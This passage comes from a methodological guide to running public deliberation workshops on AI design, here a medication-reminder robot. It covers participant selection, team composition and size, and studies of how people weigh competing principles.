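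Stratified random selection prevents the organiser from choosing individual participants. The organiser usually invites a large random sample, then draws lots among those who accept so that the final group matches the population in characteristics such as age, sex and education. This gives the best grounds for claiming that the group resembles the public, but it can't include people who decline. In Meta's first forum, most of the people surveyed at the start never took part.

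Random selection can also miss a small group of users entirely. Suppose 2% of adults need the kind of help the medication robot offers. The chance that a random group of 20 includes none of them is:

*0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%*

For this robot, purposive sampling therefore seems the better choice, with a fixed number of places for users, relatives and care workers. The organiser can fill a few more places by lottery from the general public. It would also help to ask applicants how they feel about new technology and reserve some places for people who dislike it. Recruiting through pharmacies, day centres and home-care agencies is more likely to reach users than posting on social media. The organiser should offer payment and transport, and cover the cost of a replacement carer for anyone who needs one.

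An individual task, such as DEETAS, is much better than nothing for people who can't attend a group session. But organisers shouldn't assume that it suits everyone who seems likely to struggle in a group, such as frail or shy people. In *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned several hundred constituents of two US senators to one of three conditions. Some discussed immigration reform online in groups, some worked through the same videos and trade-offs alone, and a control group only had access to the material.

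Group discussion had almost twice the overall effect of working alone across measures such as satisfaction, knowledge and civic attitudes. The researchers found little evidence that discussion was less worthwhile for women, non-white participants, people with less education or people who avoid conflict. They didn't study frailty, and all participants had agreed to join a study about politics, so the result only supports asking people which format they prefer.

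### Who sits with whom

The simplest rule is to draw lots. It's quick, and it stops the organiser from putting all the agreeable people at one table. With hundreds of participants, it also spreads different kinds of people fairly evenly. In a workshop of 20, it often doesn't. If four of the 20 receive care at home and the organiser draws four teams of five, the chance that each team gets exactly one of them is:

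*5⁴ ÷ 4,845 ≈ 13%*

(There are 4,845 ways to choose four seats out of 20, and 5⁴, or 625, of them put one person in each team.)

The alternative to random assignment is to balance the teams by background. The two EETAS papers differ on which method the pilot used. In 2022, Menon and colleagues reported that they had divided participants randomly, to reduce the effect of team members knowing each other or sharing demographic characteristics. In 2023, they reported that they had considered age, gender, race and prior experience, and had put people who knew each other in different teams. Simple random assignment wouldn't guarantee that people who knew each other were separated. They may have assigned participants randomly within these constraints, which would fit both accounts, but they don't report this in either paper.

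The difference matters to anyone who wants to repeat the procedure. When organisers balance teams by judgement, their hunches can influence the result, for example about who might be difficult. They can avoid this by writing down the limits first and then drawing lots within them.

Balancing a team by background doesn't ensure that its members disagree, because two people of different ages and jobs may want the same robot. Luo and colleagues therefore assigned people to teams by preference in the EARN study, where teams negotiated a fairness measure. They turned each person's list of favourite measures into eight numbers, one for each measure on offer. They then grouped people with similar lists and spread each group over the three teams. Three participants with identical lists, for example, each went to a different team. Every team had supporters of all three popular measures.

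Spreading people with different views across teams makes it more likely that participants will hear the other side, and it takes little effort if they answer one scenario privately before teams are assigned. But the organiser can then no longer tell from the teams how often disagreement would arise naturally. Also, if only four of 20 participants hold a view, spreading them evenly across four teams leaves each of them alone. Pairing them on two teams would give each an ally, though the other two teams would then hear nothing from them. For a view that people find hard to defend in company, giving them an ally seems more important than having every team hear it.

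### Starting with separate groups

An organiser can also let similar people talk among themselves before they meet the others. Redrup Hill and colleagues held three separate online workshops:

- 11 people who build or would use the program: four software developers and seven pathologists, the doctors who examine cell samples
- 11 representatives of professional bodies and experts in policy, law and ethics
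- 9 people from patient groups or charities and frontline health professionals

They then presented the findings to all the groups together in a fourth workshop. The groups often raised the same themes but approached them differently. On bias, for example, developers and health professionals discussed what might be missing from the training data, while ethicists and patient representatives discussed how bias could lead to distrust and unequal care.

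Participants also differed about how much patients should be told. Developers and pathologists were wary of special rules for AI, because patients aren't currently told how a laboratory processes their slides. Legal and ethical experts warned that focusing on choice might be unethical in a health service with limited resources. But participants also recognised that patients who distrust AI might have no alternative to it. A single mixed discussion might have produced only a general agreement that transparency matters.

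The project illustrates the design but doesn't show that it works better than mixing people from the start. The paper doesn't report what changed in the plenary, so readers can't tell whether patients' concerns were dropped in the meeting with 20 or so experts. The patient representatives also shared their workshop with health professionals, whom patients are perhaps most used to deferring to.

Separate groups are most useful for people who share an experience they may not want to describe in front of others. Someone who hides missed doses from a daughter won't talk about it if she is in the group, and a person who depends on a care worker may not criticise care workers in front of one. Among people in the same position, they can find out that the problem is common and work out how to describe it.

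Separating people by opinion is riskier. If everyone at a table wants the robot to stay silent, they will mostly hear reasons for silence and may leave more certain than they arrived. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) notes that researchers have found discussion can either ease or worsen polarisation, depending on who is in the group and the setting. Van der Does and Mazepus (2024), in *Does Party Identification Matter for Deliberation?*, describe a related argument from the literature that the more citizens see one another as members of opposing groups, the less likely they are to show respect or exchange arguments. That argument is about political parties, but patients and developers could also come to see each other as opposing sides.

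It therefore seems best to separate people by experience, and only briefly. The separate groups should list concerns and examples without voting or agreeing on a position, because members may feel bound to defend a position their group has adopted. Afterwards, members should join different mixed tables as individuals. A plenary in which each group sends a spokesperson is more likely to make people act as representatives of their group.

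The Geneva project used the opposite design. Bjelogrlic and colleagues mixed roles within every small group because they wanted transparency measures that were feasible, lawful and acceptable to non-experts. This saves a step, and participants learn early what other people need, but patients' own priorities are harder to see. In the last workshop, each subgroup agreed on a single rating for every proposed measure, and the researchers pooled the ratings. As with an EETAS team's record, a rating of "satisfactory" doesn't show whether the patient in the group agreed, so researchers using mixed groups should also collect individual answers, with each person's role marked on the sheet.

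### Developers in lay teams

The EETAS papers also differ on whether developers take part. The 2022 version includes the system's developers as participants, along with future users, regulators and members of the public. In the 2023 version, the developers supply the description beforehand, and only potential users and the public are listed as participants. Menon and colleagues don't explain the change, and the large workshop they were planning at the time would have included developers again.

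Having developers present helps because teams constantly ask what the robot can detect, and a developer can answer in seconds. Developers may also take an objection more seriously if they hear an 80-year-old explain why a reminder is humiliating than if they read it in a report, though nobody seems to have tested this.

If the developer is a member of the team, the others will probably defer to the developer, who knows how the robot works, even on questions about which the developer knows no more than they do. A developer who says "We can't build that" tends to end the discussion, even if they mean "we hadn't planned to". Developers also have an interest in what the team decides, since some constraints would mean months of extra work for them.

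Bjelogrlic and colleagues, who had four software developers on their panel, used a helpful rule, "the impossible does not exist", when participants sorted possible transparency measures by importance. Participants had to judge whether a measure mattered without asking whether it was feasible. The panel considered feasibility later, when it discussed concrete solutions.

For a lay workshop, a sensible compromise is to seat one or two developers at their own table. Teams can call them over to answer factual questions, and the developers then return to their table. They don't vote or comment on what the robot should do. At the end, they can listen to the teams explain their choices and ask about anything unclear.

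### What experiments on group composition found

The most detailed experiment on who speaks in small groups, *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker, 2012), put 470 people in the United States into 94 groups of five. It randomly varied the number of women in each group, from none to five, and whether the group decided by majority or unanimous vote.

Each group had to choose the fairest way to share money that its members would later earn by correcting spelling mistakes. Members could, for example, keep what they earned, split everything equally, or guarantee everyone a minimum. Groups talked for about 25 minutes on average, without a moderator, and then voted by secret ballot. Separate recordings showed how long each member had spoken. If all five members speak equally, each has 20% of the time.

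| Women in the group | Majority rule: each man | Majority rule: each woman | Unanimity: each man | Unanimity: each woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% | 13.0% | 20.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 25.5% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 17.3% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

Under majority rule, a lone woman spoke much less than the men around her, and women spoke about as much as men only in groups with four women. Under unanimity, a lone woman came close to an equal share. Karpowitz and colleagues attribute this to what the rules signal to the group, which expects to hear from everybody when every vote is necessary but can ignore two members when three votes are enough. Unanimity also helps a lone man, who took 28.9% of the speaking time in groups with four women.

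When groups decide by unanimity, the gap in speaking time between the average man and the average woman grows with the number of women. Women's own share hardly changes, though, staying between 17.3% and 17.9%. That is 2 to 3 percentage points below an equal share whatever the mix, and when there is only one man, he gets all the time the women give up. For an organiser who mainly wants to hear from women, unanimity with four women is therefore less bad than the 11-point gap suggests.

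Speaking time also affected whom members saw as influential. After the discussion, each member privately named the most influential person in the group. Where women were a minority, a woman received the most votes in 25% of groups deciding by unanimity and 13% of those deciding by majority rule. No lone woman received the most votes under majority rule. Where women were the majority, a woman received the most votes in 53% of groups under unanimity and 73% under majority rule.

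The researchers found no sign that women were quiet because others had already expressed their views. They recommend requiring unanimity where men outnumber women, and majority rule where women are a large majority. Women spoke longest in all-female groups, while men gained nothing comparable from all-male groups. This gives some support for starting with separate groups for women and men.

The contrast is clearest at the extremes. In groups with two women, the gap was 5.6 points under majority rule and 4.0 under unanimity, and only the gap under majority rule was statistically significant. Each combination had only 6 to 10 groups, so no decision should be based on a difference that small. All participants were white and non-Hispanic, because the researchers didn't have enough groups to also study race. Each group had five people, so they also couldn't test an equal split of women and men.

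Later field experiments support part of the result. Karpowitz, O'Connell and colleagues (2024), in *Strength in Numbers?*, found that teams with a male majority gave women disproportionately little influence and less often chose a woman to represent them, and then found the same in a new setting. According to Brigham Young University's article *Why Team Makeup Matters*, the teams were accounting and liberal arts students doing a group decision exercise called "Landing on the Moon". Appointing a woman as leader substantially increased women's influence, even where men were the majority. An organiser who can't change the gender mix at a table can still choose who reports its conclusions.

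Evidence from deliberative polls is more reassuring. Sumaktoyo, Nickerson and Keane (2017), in *Discussion Group Composition and Deliberation Experience*, used data from 27 polls held in 2004, in which organisers had randomly assigned people to small groups. Women, young people, non-white people and those without a college degree generally rated the experience positively. The researchers found no evidence that the presence of more people like themselves raised their ratings.

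Farrar, Green and colleagues (2009), in *Does Discussion Group Composition Affect Policy Preferences?*, studied opinions instead, in 330 random groups of about 10 people. After a day of discussion, a group's make-up had only sporadic effects on its members' opinions. J-PAL, a research centre that studies anti-poverty policy, concludes in a summary that a setting can be created in which discussion doesn't produce conformity, but that the study couldn't show which features of the setting were responsible.

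These findings are compatible with the speaking times. People may enjoy a discussion in which they say little, and a quiet member may keep an opinion that the group never hears. An unspoken opinion does no harm in a poll, because the survey afterwards records it, but a workshop loses it, because the resulting list of scenarios and constraints includes only what people say aloud.

Deliberative polls also normally have a moderator at every table and don't ask the group to decide anything, whereas Karpowitz and colleagues studied small groups that had no moderator and had to reach a decision. An EETAS team is closer to those groups, because it is small, works mostly by itself, and has to name a preferred behaviour in about half an hour. The organiser should therefore take composition seriously, but can make it matter less by collecting private answers and putting a facilitator at each table.

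Nobody has shown that these results apply to age, disability or being the only care user at a table. Avoiding lone members is still a reasonable precaution, because it takes little effort and the reasoning about minorities might apply to these cases too.

### A seating plan for 20 people

Suppose the organiser of the medication workshop has recruited 20 people: four who receive care at home, four older people who manage their own tablets, four relatives, four care workers and four members of the public. Twelve are women and eight are men. Before the workshop, each person responded by phone to one scenario in which a user refuses a reminder for a heart tablet. Twelve of the 20 want the robot to stay silent, and eight want it to remind the user anyway.

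For the first 20 minutes, participants sit in five groups of four people with the same role, shown as the rows of the table below. Each group lists situations in which the robot could help or annoy them, without voting. Participants then move into four mixed teams of five, shown as the columns, for the rest of the workshop.

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | Team 3 | Team 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receives care at home | Woman, silent | Man, silent | Woman, remind | Man, silent |
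| Manages own tablets | Man, silent | Woman, silent | Man, silent | Woman, silent |
| Relative | Woman, remind | Woman, remind | Man, silent | Man, remind |
| Care worker | Woman, remind | Woman, silent | Woman, remind | Woman, remind |
| Member of the public | Man, silent | Man, remind | Woman, silent | Woman, silent |

Every mixed team has three women and two men, three people who prefer silence and two who prefer a reminder, and two people who take tablets themselves, so nobody is the only man, woman or supporter of a view. Each team has only one person who receives care at home, which is a reason to let those who receive it talk separately first.

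To produce such a plan without choosing favourites, the organiser can do the following:

1. Write down the limits: one person from each row in every team, at least two men and two women, at least two supporters of each answer, and no relatives or close acquaintances together.
2. Draw lots within each row to decide who goes to which team.
3. Check the limits, and draw again if the plan breaks one. Only about one draw in 14 puts three women in every team, so it's easier to let a spreadsheet repeat the draw.
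4. Keep a record of the limits and the final plan, so that others can see how the teams came about.

Problems discovered late are usually easy to fix. If the relative in Team 1 turns out to be the daughter of the woman receiving care in that team, she can swap with the relative in Team 2. Both relatives are women who chose the reminder, so the swap doesn't change the balance.

The mix of three women and two men per team is a compromise. Karpowitz and colleagues found that women spoke less than men in groups with this mix, whether the group decided by majority vote or unanimously. Teams of four women and one man, deciding by majority vote, would have been better for equal speaking time, but they would require 16 women, and the workshop has 12. The facilitators should watch for women speaking less at every table, and could ask a woman to present each team's answers.

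The organiser also needs reserves. Attendance at the Geneva workshops ranged from 20 to 29. Inviting one extra person for each row would bring the total to 25. If everyone comes, the extra five can form a fifth mixed team. If a few people are missing, the organiser should fill the gaps from the same row where possible, then check that nobody is the only man or woman at a table.

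## Choosing the size of each team

The seating plan for the medication workshop puts 20 people into four teams of five. The EETAS rule allows 4 to 10 people per team, so the organiser could also have formed five teams of four or two teams of ten. If everyone speaks for the same amount of time in a 30-minute discussion, each person has seven and a half minutes in a team of four but only three in a team of ten.

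No study seems to have compared team sizes in workshops about AI, so the evidence comes from workplace teams and from experiments in which people discussed a case of plagiarism or guessed the height of the Eiffel Tower.

### Where the rule of 4 to 10 comes from

Menon and colleagues wanted teams large enough to include different perspectives but small enough for effective and fair dialogue. Their only source for their range of team sizes is *It's what you do and the way that you do it* (Curral, Forrester and colleagues, 2001), and they cited nothing else for the rule when they repeated it in 2023.

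Curral and colleagues gave 87 Portuguese work teams from several industries the Team Climate Inventory, a questionnaire about a team's objectives, participation, support for new ideas and concern for quality. Large teams scored worse, especially those under strong pressure to innovate. In the doctoral thesis *Sharedness in Work Team Innovation*, Curral (2005) describes the result more narrowly, saying that size predicted poorer processes only in teams that had to innovate, such as those in pharmaceutical research and advertising.

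This supports a preference for smaller teams, but not the numbers in the EETAS rule. Neither the study's abstract nor the summary in Curral's thesis gives 4, 10 or any other number as the size at which teams start to work less well, so the range seems to be Menon and colleagues' own judgement.

Even a precise threshold wouldn't transfer easily to a workshop. A permanent team has to divide up its work and coordinate it for months, which gets harder as the team grows, whereas an EETAS team only has to talk for an hour or two. Curral and colleagues also compared existing teams, so the large and small ones may have differed in more than size. But an EETAS team spends phase 1 inventing scenarios, which makes it more like an advertising team, where size did seem to matter, than a team doing routine work.

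Other research on workplace teams has found both advantages and disadvantages to larger teams. Wharton Magazine's *Is Your Team Too Big?* describes a study by Mueller of 238 workers in 26 teams of 3 to 20 people, in which individuals in larger teams performed worse. *Teamwork and innovation*, which draws on Hoegl's studies of project teams, also reports better teamwork in smaller teams. But *How Participative Safety Matters More in Team Innovation as Team Size Increases* reports that among 124 technology research teams, larger ones were more innovative, especially if members felt safe taking part. Curral cites a study of hospital management teams in which size had no significant effect on innovation overall, although larger teams introduced more radical changes.

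These findings may be compatible. A large team can produce more ideas simply because it has more people, even if they communicate less well. An EETAS organiser also needs ideas, but can get them from several small teams instead of one large one.

### Discussions among five and among ten people

The most useful experiment on size is in *Group Discussion as Interactive Dialogue or as Serial Monologue* (Fay, Garrod and Carletta, 2000), which randomly assigned 150 undergraduates to ten groups of five and ten groups of ten. Each participant read about a journalism student who had plagiarised another writer in his final-year thesis. They then ranked 13 issues, such as the extent of the plagiarism, the student's reasons for cheating and the university's policy, by their importance to the case.

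Each group acted as a university committee and discussed the case for about 20 minutes. The students then separated and ranked the issues again, this time according to what the group had said and agreed, so the second ranking was each student's account of the meeting and not necessarily a new opinion about Martin.

In both sizes of group, some people talked far more than others. Fay and colleagues identified the dominant speaker, the member who said the most words, and compared that person with the fifth most talkative member. They also counted how often two people spoke one after the other, to find out who mainly talked with whom. In groups of five, a student averaged about 24 such turns with their closest conversation partners and 10 with the others.

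The researchers then measured how closely members' second rankings matched, correcting for how similar their first rankings had been. They needed this correction because the dominant speakers had agreed with the rest of their group more than the quieter members had before anyone spoke.

In groups of five, students' accounts of the meeting were closest to those of the people they had talked with most, and the dominant speaker had no special influence. In groups of ten, whom a student had talked with made no difference, but students' accounts were closer to the dominant speaker's than to the fifth most talkative person's. This comparison made the dominant speaker's influence harder to detect in groups of ten, because the fifth most talkative person is the quietest member of a group of five but talks more than five of the others in a group of ten.

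The way people talked in the recordings may explain why the groups differed. Members of small groups interrupted 31% of turns, compared with 25% in large groups, even though large groups had more people who could interrupt. Turns were also shorter in small groups, averaging 16.8 words compared with 22.0 in large groups.

Small groups also talked more in pairs. In 42.2% of their three-turn sequences, the first speaker spoke again after one other person had replied, compared with 29.4% in large groups. Fay and colleagues report that the difference remains after correcting for chance, but chance alone would have produced 17% in small groups and 12% in large ones. The pattern was therefore about two and a half times as common as expected in both sizes, which makes the evidence weaker than the raw percentages suggest.

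In a second experiment, 100 people who hadn't taken part each listened to recordings of one small and one large group, and ranked the issues by their importance in each discussion. The listeners agreed with one another more about the large groups. Their rankings matched the dominant speaker's more closely than the other speaker's only for the large groups. Fay and colleagues conclude that people in a group of ten speak to the whole room, so anyone can follow them, while people in a group of five speak mainly to whoever they are answering.

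This is mostly a reason to keep teams small in an EETAS workshop. Suppose ten people discuss the heart tablet, and the most talkative one keeps bringing up the danger of a missed dose. The others may leave believing the team agreed on a reminder, even if several of them argued for silence. They might then see nothing wrong with a record sheet that lists the reminder as the team's choice.

But if the five people in a small team talk mainly in pairs, they may leave with different versions of what they agreed. The facilitator should therefore read out the preferred behaviour and the constraint before the team moves on, so that members can correct them. Developers should also expect recordings of small teams to be harder to follow.

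Fay and colleagues recommend small groups when it's important to consider the range of opinions, and large ones when the aim is to spread a particular opinion, such as a team leader's. On this advice, an organiser who wants to learn what lay people think should keep the teams small.

The result may not extend to other settings. The participants were students who talked for 20 minutes about a case in which they had no personal stake, and no facilitator managed the discussion. A good facilitator might well reduce the dominant speaker's influence in a team of ten. Fay and colleagues tested only teams of five and ten, so their experiment doesn't show where between those sizes the change happens, and it isn't evidence against teams of six or seven.

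The study randomised the size of the groups but not who dominated them, so there is another possible explanation for why the others' rankings matched the dominant person's. In a large group, the person who talks most may be the one who sums up what everyone has agreed. The rankings would then match because the summary was accurate.

A team of five does not guarantee equal influence either. In the EARN study, two people dominated the only team of five. In the experiment by Karpowitz and colleagues, where all groups had five members, a lone woman spoke much less than the men when the group decided by majority rule.

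### Dividing 20 people

The best argument for larger teams is that they are more likely to include someone with an uncommon view. Suppose 15% of the people from whom the organiser recruits think the robot should never tell anyone about a refusal, whatever the medicine. The chance that a randomly formed team includes at least one of them is:

*Team of 5: 1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 56%*

*Team of 10: 1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 80%*

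That person is also more likely to have an ally in a larger team:

| | Five teams of 4 | Four teams of 5 | Two teams of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate discussions | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Equal speaking time in 30 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Possible pairs of members in each team | 6 | 10 | 45 |
| Chance that a team includes a view held by 15% | 48% | 56% | 80% |
| Chance that it includes two or more people with that view | 11% | 16% | 46% |

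These percentages make large teams look better than they are. However the organiser divides the 20 people, the chance that at least one of them holds the view is the same:

*1 − 0.85²⁰ ≈ 96%*

Dividing participants into teams only affects how many others can hear a person's view. Teammates hear it only if the person says it aloud, and in a session of the same length, each member of a team of ten has on average half as much time to speak as each member of a team of five. Someone with an unpopular opinion may get less than that.

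In the EETAS procedure, teams swap scenarios, which makes up for part of the disadvantage of small teams. Once two teams of five have worked on the same scenario, ten people have considered it, so the chance that at least one of them holds the uncommon view is again 80%. If that person is in the team that receives the scenario, the objection doesn't come until phase 2, but that is still early enough to affect the constraints. An organiser who has asked people for their views beforehand doesn't need to rely on chance and can put two people who share an uncommon view in the same team.

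Small teams also produce more material. In 30 minutes, four teams produce two hours of discussion between them, and two teams produce one. If each team writes four to seven scenarios, four teams write 16 to 28 and two teams write 8 to 14. Some will be duplicates, but it's useful to know that several teams thought of the same conflict.

Smaller teams require more staff, since each table should ideally have its own facilitator. If an organiser has four tables of five but only two facilitators, it is probably better for each facilitator to look after two neighbouring tables than to merge the teams, because merging would halve everyone's speaking time.

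### How much information 20 answers contain

After a discussion, members of a team tend to give similar answers, because they have heard the same arguments. Twenty answers from four teams therefore contain less information than 20 answers from people who have never met. Statisticians call this clustering, and they measure the loss with the design effect:

*Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ*

Here *m* is the number of people in each team, and ρ (rho) is the intracluster correlation, roughly the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between teams. If ρ is 0, teammates' answers are no more alike than strangers' answers, so grouping people into teams loses no information. If ρ is 1, everyone in a team gives the same answer, so the team counts as one person.

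Dividing the number of participants by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that their answers are worth. If ρ is 0.1:

*Teams of 5: 20 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.1) = 20 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 14*

*Teams of 10: 20 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.1) = 20 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 10.5*

The value of 0.1 for ρ is an assumption, because nobody seems to have measured it in an EETAS workshop. If ρ were 0.3, the 20 answers would be worth about 9 independent ones in teams of five and about 5 in teams of ten. ρ could be higher in the larger teams if their members tend to adopt the dominant speaker's view. The formula applies only to answers people give after talking to their team, so 20 private answers from before the discussion still count as 20 independent ones.

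Both layouts give too few independent answers to estimate reliably how common a view is in a population. Even in a random sample, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 26 percentage points with 14 independent answers and 30 points with 10.5.

With four teams, the organiser can compare their answers. If three of the four would accept a reminder when a doctor has marked the tablet as unsafe to miss, the idea probably doesn't depend on one persuasive person. If there are only two teams and they disagree, the organiser can't tell which is unusual. All teams need to discuss at least one common scenario for this comparison, because in the normal swap they answer different ones.

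### Combining several small discussions

An experiment with factual questions suggests that a few small group discussions can produce better answers than a very large number of people answering separately. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked an audience of 5,180 people eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first had 20 seconds to answer each question alone. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight alone again.

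The researchers had complete data for 280 groups, or 1,400 people. The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 initial answers, but one or two group answers were no better than the initial answers of the same number of people. On questions the groups hadn't discussed, answering a second time reduced the error by less than 3%, so a second chance to think doesn't explain the improvement.

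After the discussion, answers were more alike within each group but differed more between groups, which is the pattern that ρ describes. Navajas and colleagues also found that taking each person from a different group, instead of whole groups, reduced the error of the averaged answers by 26%. An organiser who wants to invite a few participants to a later meeting with the developers should therefore take one or two from each team, not a whole team that got on well.

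The experiment doesn't show that five is the best size, because all the groups had five members. The questions also had correct answers that could be looked up, unlike the question of whether the robot should stay silent. The convergence within groups is therefore more likely than the gain in accuracy to apply to ethical discussions. Stafford, in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, adds that one minute is very little time for five people to discuss anything, and would like another research team to replicate the result.

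Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025), in *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, repeated the experiment with 500 people in 125 online chat groups of four. The groups' answers had 39% less error than the averages of their members' initial answers, so the benefit doesn't depend on having exactly five people or on meeting in person. Because two of the original researchers took part, this isn't quite the replication Stafford wanted, but the paper also cites three other replications.

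In those four-person chat groups, more accurate or confident members didn't contribute more on average. When the researchers ranked members by accuracy or by confidence, each rank contributed about 25% of the discussion. Individual groups could still have had one very talkative member, because the averages would even out if that person was confident in some groups and hesitant in others. Text chat may also make it easier to contribute, since nobody has to wait for a pause.

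### Team sizes in recent AI workshops

Researchers running discussions about AI have mostly used small teams. Arzberger and colleagues used groups of three for diary workshops, Bergman and colleagues used groups of four to six to discuss chatbot responses, and Luo and colleagues used groups of five or six to negotiate a fairness measure. The EETAS pilot used teams of four or five, so it provides no evidence about the other sizes Menon and colleagues recommend.

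Bjelogrlic and colleagues used larger groups in their Geneva workshops on transparency in medical AI. Participants met for about an hour in two to four mixed groups of roughly five to ten people. For the joint ratings in the last workshop, however, the researchers split each of the four groups in two. With 20 to 29 people attending, these eight subgroups would have averaged only 2.5 to 3.6 members.

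None of these projects compared team sizes. Their choices show what organisers have found workable, but may also reflect habit or how many people came.

### Five people per team

Five is a good number to plan for in a team that has to write scenarios and choose between principles, though four or six should work about as well. Planning for five allows for a dropout, whereas losing one member from a team of four leaves three people, and one of them can easily end up alone against the other two. Seven is acceptable if more people come than expected. An organiser who wants eight or more should have a skilled facilitator at every table and a reason not to form another team.

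A team of five is a fairly safe choice over a team of ten when there is no facilitator and the organiser wants to hear from everyone. Fay and colleagues' randomised experiment supports this, and each person in a smaller team has more time to speak on average. The case for five is weaker when a facilitator manages the turns, because the researchers didn't test that. There is almost no evidence for choosing five over four, six or seven, so getting exactly five isn't a good reason to turn anyone away.

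People who are hard of hearing, speak slowly or tire easily may do better in a smaller team of four, or even three, despite the risk that a team of three will split two against one. All the participants can stay together for the description of the robot and the worked example, because at that stage one person is informing everyone else.

With 40 people instead of 20, the organiser should double the number of teams, not their size. A project with 60 people could test the EETAS range by randomly assigning them to six teams of five and three teams of ten. All nine teams would discuss the heart-tablet scenario, and each member would then privately write down what their team had agreed. Nine teams are too few for a firm answer, but several organisers could run the same test and combine their results.

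## How confronting competing principles changes people's answers

The organiser shows the teams a case in which two principles conflict, such as a user who refuses a reminder to take her heart medication. The case may reveal a priority that people already have, or it may lead them to form a new view. Or the wording, the witnesses or the person asking may push them towards an answer they wouldn't otherwise give.

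These three possibilities would produce different results. If people already have a priority, they should give the same answer when the organiser asks again a week later or swaps the order of the options. If they form a view on the spot, it may differ from their first reaction, but it should last, and they should be able to give reasons for it. If the presentation influences their answers, reversing it should reverse many of them. Existing studies show signs of all three, though none tested a workshop like EETAS.

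### Accuracy against explanation

In a citizens' jury, members of the public hear expert witnesses for several days and then answer a policy question. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two juries that met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 jurors, who received £500 for five days. The organisers chose them from 451 applicants to resemble the population of England, including in how comfortable they were with automated decisions.

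The jurors considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate. In four scenarios, they chose between three systems:

- System A explains its decisions fully but is less accurate than a human expert.
- System B explains them partly and is as accurate as an expert.
- System C explains almost nothing but is more accurate than an expert.

| Scenario | System A | System B | System C |
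|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplants | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors' reasons help explain the differences. In the medical scenarios, accuracy could save a life, and jurors noted that stroke patients don't usually get an explanation of their diagnosis today. In recruitment, they doubted there was one best person for a job and thought rejected applicants could learn from feedback. In criminal justice, they wanted people to be able to challenge a decision based on biased data.

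Making the jurors choose also showed how they weighed explanations against accuracy, which ratings alone would have hidden. In the kidney scenario, 13 of the 36 said it was at least fairly important for a person to get an explanation, but 33 voted for the system that gives almost none. So at least 10 jurors (13 + 33 − 36) valued explanations, but not enough to accept a less accurate match.

The jurors' different votes on medicine and criminal justice may reflect the witnesses they heard as well as their priorities. In the medical scenarios, they heard from a kidney patient waiting for a donor and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the recruitment and criminal justice scenarios, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, but not from a rejected applicant or a defendant. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the votes. An organiser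 who compares two settings should therefore have the same kinds of people speak about both.

The two juries voted similarly in three scenarios but not in recruitment, where Manchester's jurors split evenly between the three systems and 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose System B. Both juries had seen the same materials and presentations, so a single jury can give a misleading result. The published votes were all taken after the discussions, so they don't show whether five days of evidence changed anyone's mind.

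### Choosing without knowing your own position

The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people should choose principles for a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in that society. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested this idea in five online experiments with 2,508 people (*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, 2023).

Each participant played a game in a group of four, harvesting trees from fields that ranged from sparse to dense. The other three players were bots, though most participants thought they were human. An AI assistant could either help the players with the worst fields or maximize the harvest by helping those with the best. Some participants chose the assistant's principle before they knew which field they would get, and the others chose afterwards.

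In four of the five experiments, people behind the veil were more likely to choose helping the worst-off. The odds ratio was 9.3 in the first experiment and between 2.2 and 4.5 in the next three. With an odds ratio of 2, for example, support would rise from 50% to 67%.

People's mention of fairness when explaining their choices behind the veil predicted those choices far better than their political views or attitudes to risk did. But they gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have been describing their choice rather than what led to it.

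Weidinger and colleagues then randomly assigned participants a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. In the second experiment, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off would now have lost out by keeping that principle. Among them, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept it, compared with 30% of those who had not. This suggests that the veil helped people form a view that lasted.

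Part of the difference has a simpler explanation. People who already knew they had a poor field had a selfish reason to choose help for the worst-off, and that reason disappeared when they got a better field. People behind the veil had chosen without knowing what would benefit them. The extra round was also hypothetical, so they probably lost nothing by keeping the principle.

The fifth experiment used the same bar charts but called the options only "Principle A" and "Principle B". The veil no longer had a statistically significant effect, which suggests that words such as "most disadvantaged" had led people to think about fairness. But with 235 participants, the experiment could have missed a smaller effect. If organisers replace all moral wording with neutral labels to avoid bias, participants may no longer see the moral question.

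In the medication workshop, participants could choose a rule for the robot as if they didn't know whether they would be the user, her daughter or the care worker. This is only a thought exercise, since they know their real roles. The organiser should ask for their ordinary answers first and keep both. If a user answering as herself wants the robot to stay silent, but when imagining she doesn't know her role wants it to give a reminder, both answers are useful to the organiser.

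### Whether people repeat their choices

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as years of life gained and time spent waiting. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 choices in each. Six of the choices appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered so that people would be less likely to recognise the repeats.

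The second and larger of their two studies analysed 52 people. When nearly everybody agreed about a case, individuals gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. In the three controversial cases, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will still give two different answers on two separate occasions about a quarter of the time:

*2 × 0.86 × 0.14 ≈ 24%*

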